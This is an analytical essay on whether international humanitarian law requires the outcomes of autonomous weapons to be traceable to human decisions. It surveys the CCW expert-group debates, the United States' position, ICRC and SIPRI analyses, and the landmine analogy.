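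The main reason to ban such weapons, rather than compensate their victims, is prevention. As Costa Rica's fear of impunity suggests, the threat of punishment can't restrain soldiers who know that nobody will answer for what a weapon does, and a commander or a government might even prefer the weapon for that reason. Prosecutors could not correct this afterwards, because they would have nobody to prosecute.

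In September 2026, Pakistan gave a reason for the law to address the weapon as well as its user. It distinguished care, a standard for people's conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A diligent commander could satisfy a rule that required only care, whatever the system was capable of doing. Pakistan was discussing control over a weapon's effects, but its reasoning also applies to tracing, because even a diligent user cannot trace an outcome to human agency if the weapon's design prevents it. The Secretary-General's summary includes the view that states must not design these weapons in a way that prevents responsibility or accountability. The draft articles from the United States and its allies contain a similar limit on design, although the United States rejects a general duty to trace outcomes.

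### Why killing might require a human agent

The ethical argument holds whether or not a court can find a defendant. Sri Lanka told the GGE in 2020 that, however precise the targeting, the real issue is whether it is appropriate to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies. According to Human Rights Watch, Sri Lanka thought serious ethical objections would remain even if an autonomous weapon could make every judgement that humanitarian law requires. Egypt similarly wrote in 2024 that even if an algorithm can determine what is legal, it "can never be programmed to determine what is ethical". Costa Rica and Fiji objected that these weapons reduce people to data points.

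These objections do not explain why a human agent would make killing more acceptable. Austria offered an explanation in the chair's summary of a conference it held in Vienna in April 2024. By late May, 20 states, including Austria, had associated themselves with the summary. According to it, the law on the use of force rests on "the informed, moral engagement of human decision makers", and this engagement makes people responsible for the outcomes. A person deciding whether to kill can weigh the reasons, recognize what the victim stands to lose, and refuse, whereas a weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile does none of this. If killing in war is permissible only when somebody has weighed the reasons for it, a death that nobody considered is wrong even if the victim was a lawful target.

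But soldiers have long killed people they never considered individually, as when an artillery crew shells a trench. Anyone who accepts artillery but rejects autonomous weapons has to explain the difference. One possible explanation draws on Ireland's demand for a direct connection between human reasons and consequences. The artillery officer has a reason to fire at that trench at that moment. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a wide area for a day has a reason to attack a type of target, but who dies depends on what the sensors happen to pick up. Directness is a matter of degree, so this argument is stronger against long, wide searches than against short ones.

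The ethical argument also supports a different rule from the argument about accountability. If a commander releases a weapon that hunts enemy soldiers, understands it thoroughly and accepts the blame for any error, the outcomes trace to her, but Sri Lanka's objection still applies because a machine selected the people who died. The objection would not apply to a Phalanx gun that shot down a missile over open sea, even if nobody could establish who had switched the gun to automatic, because no machine would have taken a human life.

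Some states therefore propose a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Fiji would ban all of them, and Austria would ban those that select and engage people in a way that violates human dignity or the principles of humanity. At the 2020 meeting, Human Rights Watch counted at least 13 states that objected to using autonomous weapons against people.

Several governments use the Martens clause to bring ethics into existing law. The clause, which appears in several humanitarian law treaties, says that in cases no treaty covers, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. These governments told the Secretary-General that using autonomous weapons without human control would probably violate the clause. Others thought that applying humanitarian law properly was the most effective way to meet ethical concerns. On that view,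 human agency needs no protection beyond the ordinary rules on attack.

### What states combine with traceability

Few states base the case for prohibition on traceability alone. The Secretary-General's report lists the characteristics that governments think would make an autonomous weapon impossible to operate lawfully. The list includes effects that people cannot reliably predict, anticipate, understand or explain, and effects that they cannot limit and control, but it does not mention untraceable effects.

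Traceability appears in a draft sixth protocol to the CCW, which 13 delegations, most of them Latin American, first proposed in 2022. Three more have since joined them. The protocol would prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, including systems whose operation nobody can predict, explain, anticipate, understand or trace. The other four verbs suggest that "trace" refers to a property of the system. The sponsors address responsibility in a separate recommendation that meaningful human control must leave a human user legally and morally responsible for what an attack does. Costa Rica, one of the sponsors, repeats the five criteria in its own submission, where the UN's translation from Spanish has "tracked" instead of "traced".

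Human control is a much more common basis for a ban. Human Rights Watch counted at least 30 states that used the term, out of the 46 that spoke at the 2020 meeting. Colombia and Ireland valued human control as a means to accountability, but Pakistan and Italy stressed compliance with humanitarian law, and the Arab Group also worried that the weapons would spread to armed groups. Even Ireland, which demands an unambiguous line of responsibility, does not include this in its criteria for prohibition. It would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, that people cannot sufficiently predict, control or understand, or that select and engage targets without the necessary human control.

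France and Germany would prohibit systems that operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This comes close to a traceability rule, since a weapon outside any chain of command has no commander to answer for it. But both governments combine the chain of command with human control, and neither makes traceability a separate ground for a ban.

Cuba comes closest to treating a lack of traceability as enough to prohibit a weapon. It would prohibit systems that are unpredictable *or* that prevent the attribution of responsibility, so even a fully predictable weapon could be banned. But Cuba also wants to ban all fully autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the use of force, so adding the attribution test would probably rule out few other weapons.

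## The United States' denial and the reasons for it

The United States agrees that people must answer for how they use autonomous weapons. It denies that the law of war also sets a separate test, such as a fixed degree of human control or a duty to make a weapon traceable. The word "traceable" came up on 2 September 2026, when the GGE discussed the paragraph of the chair's draft that contained it.

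### What the United States denied

The paragraph recommended that states make sure people understand what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do. Under one subparagraph, the systems should identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate had serious concerns about this subparagraph and said that no norm of IHL requires anyone to understand a weapon in the abstract. The United States was willing to work with some of the terms if the text explained how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Its own version tied understanding, anticipated effects and reliability to those rules, and left out "traceable" and "explainable".

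The delegate did not discuss the word "traceable" on its own or mention tracing an outcome to a person. Taken literally, the objection was to technical traceability as a requirement separate from the rules on attack.

The United States' denial that outcomes must trace to human agency follows from its statements about human control. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report that American representatives told the GGE in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that existing law does not require "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". On 1 September 2026, according to another United Nations transcript, the delegation said that control and human judgement are components of compliance with IHL but are not, and should not become, legal rules or standards. One can readily infer that a state with this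 view could hardly accept a separate legal duty to show that every outcome traces to a human decision.

An earlier draft was ambiguous between the two meanings. It called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This most naturally means that users must be able to trace the effects, but it could also mean that the effects must trace back to the users. Human Rights Watch quoted the passage in January 2026 when it asked the chair to restore it, and the four terms were back in the draft by September.

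The United States denies that the law requires outcomes to be traceable to human agency, but its position still allows a good deal of tracing in practice. In its 2024 submission, it wrote that automatic logs of a weapon's operation could strengthen accountability by helping people investigate how the weapon performed and how its users employed it. It cited a working paper it had given the GGE in 2019. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states had endorsed by May 2024, calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation that defence personnel can audit. The declaration, like the Pentagon's own "traceable" principle, is a matter of policy rather than law.

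### A weapon as a means of attack

The United States starts from the premise, which the GGE adopted by consensus in 2019, that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. It concludes that an autonomous weapon is only a means by which somebody attacks, however much of the targeting the weapon does after launch. On 2 September its delegate objected to a clause against making civilians the object of attack "by" these weapons and wanted "by means of" instead, on the grounds that a weapon is not a person and cannot have an object of attack.

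If the weapon is a means, somebody has used it, and that person remains responsible even though the weapon chose the target. The United States wrote in 2024 that a state remains responsible for all acts of its armed forces, including any use of autonomous weapons, and that individuals remain responsible for their own conduct. Using such a weapon "does not provide a basis for excluding legal responsibility". Within a force, each person's duties depend on their role and on whether they have the authority to make the judgement in question, so a planner and an operator may have different duties in the same attack. On this account, a tracing rule would address a problem that the law has already solved.

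The United States reads the GGE's guiding principles in the same way. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), its statement to the group on 21 September, said that work on how IHL applies was critical to implementing several of the other principles, including the two on human responsibility and accountability. On this reading, those principles would take their content from existing law instead of adding to it.

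Bangladesh gave the fullest reply to this in the September debate. It agreed that machines cannot bear responsibility and that state responsibility is fundamental, but it argued that investigators must also be able to identify the individuals responsible for the gravest violations. It warned that autonomous systems could weaken the chain through which international law operates if they gradually separate decision makers from the consequences of force. The reply exposes a gap in the American reasoning, since the fact that a machine is not responsible does not show that some person is. Nearly every strike has a user, but that user may not have done anything blameworthy.

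The draft articles from the United States and its allies are also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the American claim, because they prohibit designs that would leave users without responsibility for an attack. If users could never lose that responsibility, no design could fall under the prohibition. The United States may mean the clause only as a safeguard that restates the principle. But if it accepts that a design could leave no user responsible, its dispute with a state such as Costa Rica is narrower than it looks, because both would ban such a weapon and would disagree about how many weapons fit that description.

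### Decisions made with the information available

IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information available to them at the time. The United States takes this wording from the GGE's 2019 report and relies on it throughout. Compliance depends on whether a commander decided properly, and a bad result alone does not show that she broke the law.

The draft articles apply this standard to combatants who rely on a weapon to identify, select or engage targets, requiring them to do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the combatant expects the function to perform, what alternatives ordinary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. A captain with missiles seconds away has strong grounds for relying on a Phalanx. A planner who has a week to prepare a strike near a town and a crewed aircraft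 available would need much better evidence before sending a loitering munition.

On this reasoning, an accident is not necessarily a violation. American military policy uses the term "unintended engagement" for an attack on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, and treats it as a risk to reduce through design and testing. If a munition hits a bus because of a sensor fault that nobody could have foreseen, the commander may have broken no rule. If every harmful outcome had to be traced to someone who can be blamed, investigators would have to look for a culprit even when there is none.

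Israel made a related argument against a ban on attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate. It said that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected collateral damage, but does not make the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects a separate condition of lawful use, since unexpected things often happen on the battlefield. Austria found this objection hard to understand because it thought the prohibition fully reflected the basic principles of IHL.

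Supporters of traceability can accept most of the American premise. Bangladesh said that it did not want automatic liability for commanders, programmers, operators or manufacturers, and Chile rejected any reading of the draft that would impose responsibility without the elements the law requires. Tracing an outcome to a decision only identifies the decision, which a court must still judge by what the person who made it knew.

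Pakistan replied that people need predictability and reliability to judge an attack beforehand, and traceability and explainability to investigate effectively and establish individual accountability afterwards. Brazil agreed that accountability depends on traceability and explainability. This seems right, if incomplete, because investigators without logs may be unable to tell a foreseeable mistake from a malfunction. A law that judges people on the information they had gives investigators a reason to preserve that information.

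The United States accepts that logs help, but it opposes making investigative practice a legal obligation. Under one paragraph of the draft, states must ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. The American delegate wanted "should" instead of "must", because the paragraph presented good practice as an obligation. Russia had earlier called the same paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan disagreed, because the text left each state free to choose its own mechanism and because Pakistan regarded the duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations as well established in customary law.

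Ireland raised a different difficulty, that a good-faith judgement at launch becomes less meaningful the longer a weapon operates. It proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates, so that a single determination before activation could not replace human judgement indefinitely. Singapore doubted that this was feasible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point beyond which nobody can call off the attack.

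According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, the United States said it appreciated Ireland's concern and proposed that, where feasible, forces should be able to watch over the weapon and step in, for example by calling off an attack or changing its target. The feasibility condition matters for traceability because, if intervention is not feasible, the last human decision may be the launch, perhaps hours before the strike.

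### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The United States does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its own policies, and in a 2018 working paper it argued that a focus on control would obscure the real issues. It distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement over the use of force. An operator might control every function of a system and still exercise almost no judgement, if he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes the system recommends.

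Conversely, taking control away from a person can carry out that person's intention. The United States' example is the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. While the system is in control, the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

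This disagreement over wording came to a head at the GGE's March 2026 session. Mako and Al-Thani count more than 70 states that supported a binding standard of human control, under various names. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, arguing that this better reflected the flexible standard in American defence policy while satisfying IHL.

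Each part of the phrase makes it less demanding than "human control". "Good faith" implies an honest assessment of the information available. "Judgement" concerns the human decision to use force, and "care" requires diligence but not the ability to steer or stop the weapon. A commander could probably demonstrate all of this with her orders, the briefings she received and the test results she read, without reconstructing what the weapon did after launch. Pakistan was criticising this weakness when it distinguished between care and capacity.

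By September the chair had proposed a compromise draft that referred to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer qualified "control". The United States welcomed the change because the group had never agreed on "human control", and because forces have for decades built automated control measures into weapons to give effect to human judgements. Pakistan objected that only people set a weapon's targets and the area and duration of its use, and that leaving out "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself.

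The United States did name three measures that it considers always necessary under the rules on attack: using these weapons within a responsible chain of command and control, assessing the anticipated effects, and taking measures to limit civilian harm. How thorough the assessment must be would still depend on what is feasible, including the time available. None of the three requires anyone to record or reconstruct an attack afterwards.

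One reply to the objection that IHL contains no rule of human control came from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It did not consider this a new standard, because existing rules already oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The American proposals on limiting civilian harm come fairly close to this position but do not use "control" as a legal standard.

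Others replied that states are free to go further than existing law. Ireland called IHL a floor, not a ceiling, and noted that the CCW's amended protocol on mines contains technical design specifications that general IHL does not clearly prescribe. Austria had made the same point at a 2025 consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions as one of the instruments that added to IHL in response to humanitarian concerns, and said that it is the job of states to develop the law in this way.

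Norway conceded that the measures in the paragraph containing "traceable" might not be direct obligations under IHL. It supported them as practical steps towards compliance and noted that the paragraph used non-binding language. The United States can therefore be right about existing law without settling whether states should agree on traceability. To oppose traceability as a recommendation, it must also argue that the terms are too detached from the rules on attack, or that a new standard would do harm.

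Mako and Al-Thani, who describe the American position with some sympathy, doubt that operators can maintain flexible judgement in high-volume operations. They cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target generated by Lavender, a software system, and often just approved its recommendations. Lavender proposed targets to people and was not an autonomous weapon, and the analysts acknowledge that American rules differ markedly. The United States also criticizes the kind of conduct reported, in its example of the operator who presses a button by reflex. But because its standard of "appropriate" judgement sets no minimum, a commander cannot use it to determine when twenty seconds is too short.

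### The civilian cost of a fixed standard

The United States also argues that banning or restricting weapons for their autonomous features could endanger the people such rules are meant to protect, because armed forces may keep using older "dumb" weapons that pose greater risks to civilians. It even suggests that IHL may encourage the use of autonomous functions when they make attacks more precise.

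It describes several ways this might work. Software that combines data from different sensors could identify targets more accurately. A weapon that can strike a chosen point on a target at a chosen angle may need less force. Commanders might also wait longer before firing if they have a better picture of where civilians are, or if an uncrewed system is at risk instead of a pilot, which the 2024 submission calls "tactical patience". These mechanisms are plausible, but the United States supports them with general reasoning and the record of missile defence systems, not with figures comparing civilian deaths.

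One reason to doubt the humanitarian benefit is that the newest systems may be unreliable. A few weeks before the March 2026 session, the US Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. His remark concerned the most advanced general-purpose models of early 2026, not the much older and narrower technology used in a Phalanx, and developers may overcome the problem. Still, it suggests that the humanitarian benefit depends on the system and cannot be assumed for all autonomous weapons.

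The strength of the argument against traceability depends on what kind of traceability a rule would require. A duty to keep logs would rarely make a weapon less accurate, and the United States itself expects logs to help. A strict demand for explainability could do more damage, because it might exclude a neural network that identifies targets well but whose individual outputs engineers cannot fully explain. Even France, which supports the terms, said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning, and asked for the qualifier "adequately".

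Requiring traceability to human agency is the hardest case. The requirement could exclude a network of sensors and launchers that harms fewer civilians than the alternative, only because no single person understands the whole network. Someone who cares most about the number of deaths would probably allow it, but Sri Lanka and others who think a human being must decide who dies would not. Better accuracy data therefore could not settle this part of the dispute.

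Mako and Al-Thani also report the more directly military argument that fixed standards would disadvantage American forces against adversaries who face no such limits. This is a reason to want any new rule to bind everyone, but it does not affect what IHL already requires.

### States that share the American view

Several states opposed the word "traceable" in September 2026, but for different reasons, and few of them accept the whole American argument.

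Russia, Israel and India complained mainly that the term was unclear. Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how to apply them. It offered to work on definitions, which suggests it might accept a clearer text. However, it had told the Secretary-General in 2024 that there were no convincing grounds for new limits on these weapons. Israel said it did not know what standards "explainable" and "traceable" set or how they relate to compliance with IHL, which it considers sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons.

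India was willing to discuss "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two terms. It said that they are not specific to IHL, that they lack a common interpretation, and that nobody knows what they would entail for weapon design. In the same statement, India asked states to ensure proper tracing and record keeping throughout a weapon's life cycle to stop terrorists from acquiring it. India evidently does not object to tracing as such, but it wants to know where a weapon is and who holds it, which is a separate question from who is accountable for a strike.

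China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" on grounds of sovereignty. It thought international rules should respect national circumstances and not intrude too far into domestic affairs. Unlike the United States, China was not averse to human control and had called it a core element of the text the day before.

South Korea, which co-sponsored the draft articles, takes a middle position. It found the American comments helpful and regards control measures as examples of what IHL may require in a given situation, not as a list that applies every time. But it was ready to accept the subparagraph with "traceable" in it. To reassure the others, it suggested moving the concepts to a separate paragraph that would only encourage states to pursue them. Australia also sees control and human judgement as a means of complying with IHL, not as a separate obligation.

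Turkey supports the American view of control more firmly. It argued that a customary rule needs both consistent state practice and a sense of legal obligation, and that human control over the use of force does not yet meet that test because practice is still forming. Turkey later stated, according to the United Nations records of the session, that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL.

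Turkey rejected the American claim that existing law settles who is responsible. It told the group that individual criminal responsibility is well established in general, but that its application to engagements without human intervention is not. Turkey thought it was unclear which individual is responsible in such cases, and on what factual basis. It therefore wanted the text to say that states "should", not "must", ensure individual accountability. The chair replied that the draft included terms such as traceability because of this difficulty.

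## Whether existing humanitarian law requires tracing

The main treaties of humanitarian law do not expressly require the outcome of an attack to be traceable to a person. Any such requirement would have to come from duties the treaties do contain, most likely the ban on indiscriminate attacks, the duty to take precautions, the legal review of new weapons, and the duties to investigate and punish war crimes. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which sets out the rules on attacks and reviews, but it is bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions and by the customary versions of many of the protocol's rules.

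### Duties before an attack and duties after it

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin's 2022 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes forward-looking rules from backward-looking ones. Forward-looking rules prescribe what people must do, for example when they plan an attack. Backward-looking rules determine who is responsible for a violation after it happens. The study observed that the GGE had spent most of its time on forward-looking rules.

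Forward-looking duties depend on what people expect. Singapore made this point in September 2026, when it asked the chair to keep the word "anticipated" in a reference to the effects of force. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction. The delegate cited International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentaries, under which states assess a weapon's effects from its normal, intended or expected use.

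A commander can therefore fulfil these duties even if nobody can later reconstruct the attack. Suppose she sends a loitering munition against radars in an empty desert, after checking that there are no civilian radars in range and that the weapon performed well in tests. If the munition and all its data burn up, the loss of evidence does not make a lawful attack unlawful. If she had never considered whether civilians were there, she would be in breach even with a complete log of the attack.

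For the same reason, a duty to trace outcomes is easier to derive from backward-looking rules. The forward-looking rules still matter to the dispute because they determine what someone must know before using a weapon. A person who knew enough can usually be held responsible for the result.

### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Customary law contains the same prohibition, which therefore also binds the United States, although it has not ratified the Protocol. A separate customary rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

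The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, applies both rules to autonomous weapons in detail. The test for a weapon is whether people can use it lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances, and the test for an attack is whether they can do so in the circumstances at hand. The ICRC argues that, in either case, users who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do cannot direct it or limit its effects, so using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Its example is a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier. Activating it where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or without knowing what else might do so, would be an indiscriminate attack.

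The ICRC expects users to understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile (the shape, heat signature or other features that trigger a strike), the risk of malfunction and how an enemy might deceive it. The ICRC compares this to what the user of a precision-guided bomb needs to know. Someone who doesn't know whether the bomb follows GPS or a laser cannot tell whether false GPS signals or a smokescreen will send it off course.

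The ICRC wants users to be able to explain the weapon's effects beforehand, so that they can direct it. The word "explain" brings this reading close to technical traceability, but a munition that records nothing can pass this test if its user knows what will trigger it. Without that knowledge, even a fully logged weapon fails. The ICRC also holds, as it repeated to the GGE in September 2026, that people must control a weapon's effects but not necessarily the weapon itself. They exercise this control before and during the attack, whether or not anyone records it.

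The ban on indiscriminate attacks does more to secure tracing to human agency. In the earlier case of the networked strike on a civilian bus, no officer understood the combined system. On the ICRC's reading, whoever activated the network without knowing what could trigger it launched an indiscriminate attack and can be held responsible for it. If so, existing law already forbids much of what supporters want a tracing rule to forbid. It would not cover a strike by people who had good reason to think they understood the network but were wrong.

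Not all states accept this reading. Israel, for example, denies that the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects is a separate condition of lawful use. The ICRC also argues that commanders can know the behaviour of complex swarms only as a probability distribution, and concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning. This conclusion seems hasty, because artillery shells also land in a spread, and gunners use the known spread to decide how close to houses they can fire. A commander who knows how often a swarm misidentifies targets, and under what conditions, may be able to limit its effects in the same way. The ICRC's concern is more convincing for a system that keeps learning after launch, because earlier tests no longer describe how it behaves.

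### Proportionality and precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians and places the more specific duties of precaution, including assessing proportionality, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an earlier SIPRI study (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), describes these rules as generally accepted customary law, which would bind the United States to their substance.

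Of the rules on attacks, Article 57 comes closest to requiring a human agent. It assigns duties to those who plan or decide upon an attack, so if nobody does either, nobody has carried out those duties. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that they remain accountable for this determination.

Boulanin and colleagues found that some participants in the talks want a single person, usually a commander, to be responsible for using the weapon and for its effects, while others think several people can share that responsibility. Boulanin and colleagues thought the law did not clearly settle the matter, and the plural "those who" in Article 57 leaves room for sharing. If several people can share responsibility, the article ensures that people made decisions, but it may not ensure that any one of them considered the strike as a whole.

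Who has to make the judgement also depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each time the weapon selects and engages a target is an attack, and that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike that might occur, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The United States wrote in a 2019 working paper, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, that activating a weapon might not be an attack and that a single firing might be only part of an attack.

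In the American view, the legally relevant decision may be the approval of a wider operation. The ICRC accepts something similar when several strikes serve one purpose. A force that sends loitering munitions against the radars of an air defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the attack on the whole system. The crew that launches a munition may know little about the wider plan, so a superior may be better placed to judge proportionality. Investigators may look to different people under the two views, but under both, a human decision lies behind the strike.

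Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that these rules imply predictability but did not claim that they imply traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, they thought traceability was most relevant to the paragraph on investigations.

The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch. In the ICRC's view, neither giving instructions beforehand nor choosing a weapon that deactivates itself is enough on its own to fulfil this duty. A commander may have to use a non-autonomous weapon if that is feasible and would let someone intervene to reduce civilian harm. Commanders need live information about the attack to meet this duty, but the duty does not require anyone to save that information.

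An indirect argument for saving a weapon's data is that commanders must act on the information reasonably available to them from all sources. If a munition hit a bus last week, a commander who wants to use the same model tomorrow needs to know whether it mistook the bus for a troop carrier or lost its navigation signal. A force that cannot reconstruct its errors will make worse estimates of civilian harm. Article 57 therefore has a little bearing on technical traceability, but further tests or witness reports may supply the same information, and the article requires only what is feasible.

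### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but it binds only the protocol's parties. Boulanin and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether customary law extends this duty to other states. The United States set up a review process in 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Ukraine told the GGE in September 2026 that some non-parties have effective reviews while some parties have none, and described legal review as an emerging international standard.

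Article 36 has no traceability standard of its own, so a reviewer could reject an untraceable weapon only if another rule made its use unlawful. The ICRC says a weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable so that the reviewer can check it against the "prospective and post-attack requirements" of the law. The ICRC does not list the post-attack requirements. They could include the duty to investigate, but they could also be duties to collect the wounded or clear unexploded munitions, which do not depend on who ordered the strike.

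The review duty implies a modest form of technical traceability. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning. They can do this only if they know which version they reviewed and what has changed since. A military that let contractors alter a target recognizer in small, unrecorded steps could not tell when a new review was due. But such records cover the weapon's design history, not a particular attack or the person who launched it. Bo and colleagues suggest that states could also assess how opaque a system is during the review, to make later investigations easier.

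### The duty to investigate and punish

The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, provide the most direct legal support for tracing. Each party must pass laws that punish grave breaches, search for the people who allegedly committed or ordered them, and bring those people before its own courts, whatever their nationality, or hand them over to another party. It must also suppress all other violations, but can do so through disciplinary and administrative measures as well as trials.

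Grave breaches under the Geneva Conventions are mainly crimes against people in enemy hands, such as killing prisoners. Additional Protocol I added wilful attacks on civilians and certain indiscriminate attacks. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so its duty to investigate an unlawful strike rests largely on customary law, which requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces, or on their territory. Ukraine told the GGE that the duties to suppress violations and to have effective means of investigating them are customary and not purely an internal matter for each state.

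Since criminal courts try people, an investigator who suspects a war crime has to work back from the strike to whoever decided on it. To this extent, the law requires states to try to trace outcomes to human agency. But the duty to search for culprits depends on an allegation of a serious crime, which normally involves a guilty state of mind, so it does not cover every accident.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025 said that states must ensure individual accountability for the use of autonomous weapons "in accordance with their obligations under IHL". This wording ties accountability to existing duties and does not add a requirement to trace every outcome.

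A state can also fulfil this duty without identifying anyone, as long as it investigates properly. According to Bo and colleagues, investigators should act in good faith and use all feasible means, but there are no universal guidelines on how to do so, and each state largely decides which evidence it collects and how. Visiting the site may not be feasible while fighting continues.

The Conventions do not require weapons to record what they do. Bo and colleagues describe recording and reporting mechanisms as good practice, and the sentence on operational logs that Utrecht University proposed in September used "should" instead of "must". In 2018, the United Kingdom told the GGE that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers" behind any capability it fields, along with a record of their assessments. This is also a statement of good practice, but it is closer to tracing to human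 agency than the technical meaning of "traceable" that the UK delegate described in 2026.

There are practical reasons to want more tracing than the law requires. Bo and colleagues warn that complex, opaque systems can make it harder to tell a design defect from malice or neglect. They also cite criticism that past inquiries too often treated misconduct or systemic failures as regrettable accidents. Without technical evidence, an inquiry can more easily conclude that an incident was an accident, and outsiders have less basis for disputing that conclusion.

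The study draws a stronger conclusion from the duty to investigate, arguing that a weapon that prevented states from tracing conduct "would likely be incompatible with IHL and should not be deployed". It also quotes a 2020 paper in which Portugal said the use of force must always be "retraceable to the human being operating the machine". If existing law contains such a rule, that rule should apply equally to older weapons that strike without anyone choosing the victim.

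### The landmine

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980) defines a mine as a munition that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Nobody chooses the victim, and the soldier who buried the mine may have left the area years earlier. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

States nevertheless chose to regulate most landmines under the CCW rather than ban them all. In 1996 they strengthened the 1980 rules in response to what the UN disarmament office's page *CCW Amended Protocol II* describes as a growing worldwide problem. Under *Amended Protocol II*, to which the United States is a party, each party to a conflict is "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it". It must also clear, remove, destroy or maintain them, and record where it laid its mines.

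This is strong evidence against a rule that someone must have decided on each victim. Such a rule would already have made every victim-activated mine unlawful, leaving little reason to negotiate detailed limits on their use. The protocol also makes the party to the conflict responsible for the mines it uses, even if nobody can identify the soldier who laid them. A separate article requires penal sanctions for individuals who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol.

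Landmines are weaker evidence against a tracing rule that an earlier human decision would satisfy. Boulanin and colleagues note that the protocol defines indiscriminate use by the "placement" of a mine, and they suggest that activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent. On that reading, the explosion can be traced to the decisions to order and lay the mine. Such a rule could allow mines, but it would also allow almost every autonomous weapon.

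Those who distinguish mines from newer weapons can reply that a mine is easier to understand. A simple pressure mine stays where soldiers put it and reacts to weight in a fixed way, so whoever lays it knows roughly what will set it off and can fairly be held responsible. A mobile weapon with a learned target recognizer may encounter objects in places its user never considered. This difference is real, but it concerns how well users can foresee a weapon's effects, which the ban on indiscriminate attacks already addresses.

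According to Reaching Critical Will, the campaign group Mines Action Canada said in the 2025 talks that the drafters of the CCW, around 1980, did not envisage weapons with such a high level of autonomy on battlefields or borders. The absence of a tracing rule for mines may therefore be weak evidence of what states would want for a weapon that chooses among targets over a wide area. But this is an argument for making new law, which Mines Action Canada was urging states to do, and it does not show that existing law already requires tracing.

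Others might see the landmine as a warning. The ICRC recounts that a 1907 convention required certain automatic sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and that the 1996 landmine rules called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states still thought these measures insufficient for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997, in a treaty the United States has not joined. The ICRC uses this history to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But states banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects, not because investigators could not find out who had laid them, and the ban left anti-vehicle mines lawful.

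### Whether a requirement can be implicit

Boulanin and colleagues argue that humanitarian law requires tracing, though no rule states this requirement. In their view, using an autonomous weapon lawfully presupposes that people can foresee whether its effects would be unlawful, operate it within the rules on attacks, and trace its operation and effects back to the relevant human agents. Without tracing, nobody could assess or impose responsibility for violations.

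Utrecht University's argument about predictability rests on the same principle, that a duty implies whatever people need to perform it. This is a sound way to interpret a legal duty, but the result depends on what performing the duty requires. A commander cannot estimate the harm from a weapon whose effects she cannot foresee. An investigator, however, can often use written orders, radio messages and interviews to learn who ordered a strike, even if the weapon recorded nothing. The duty to investigate therefore implies that there should be some way to find the responsible person, but the weapon itself need not provide it.

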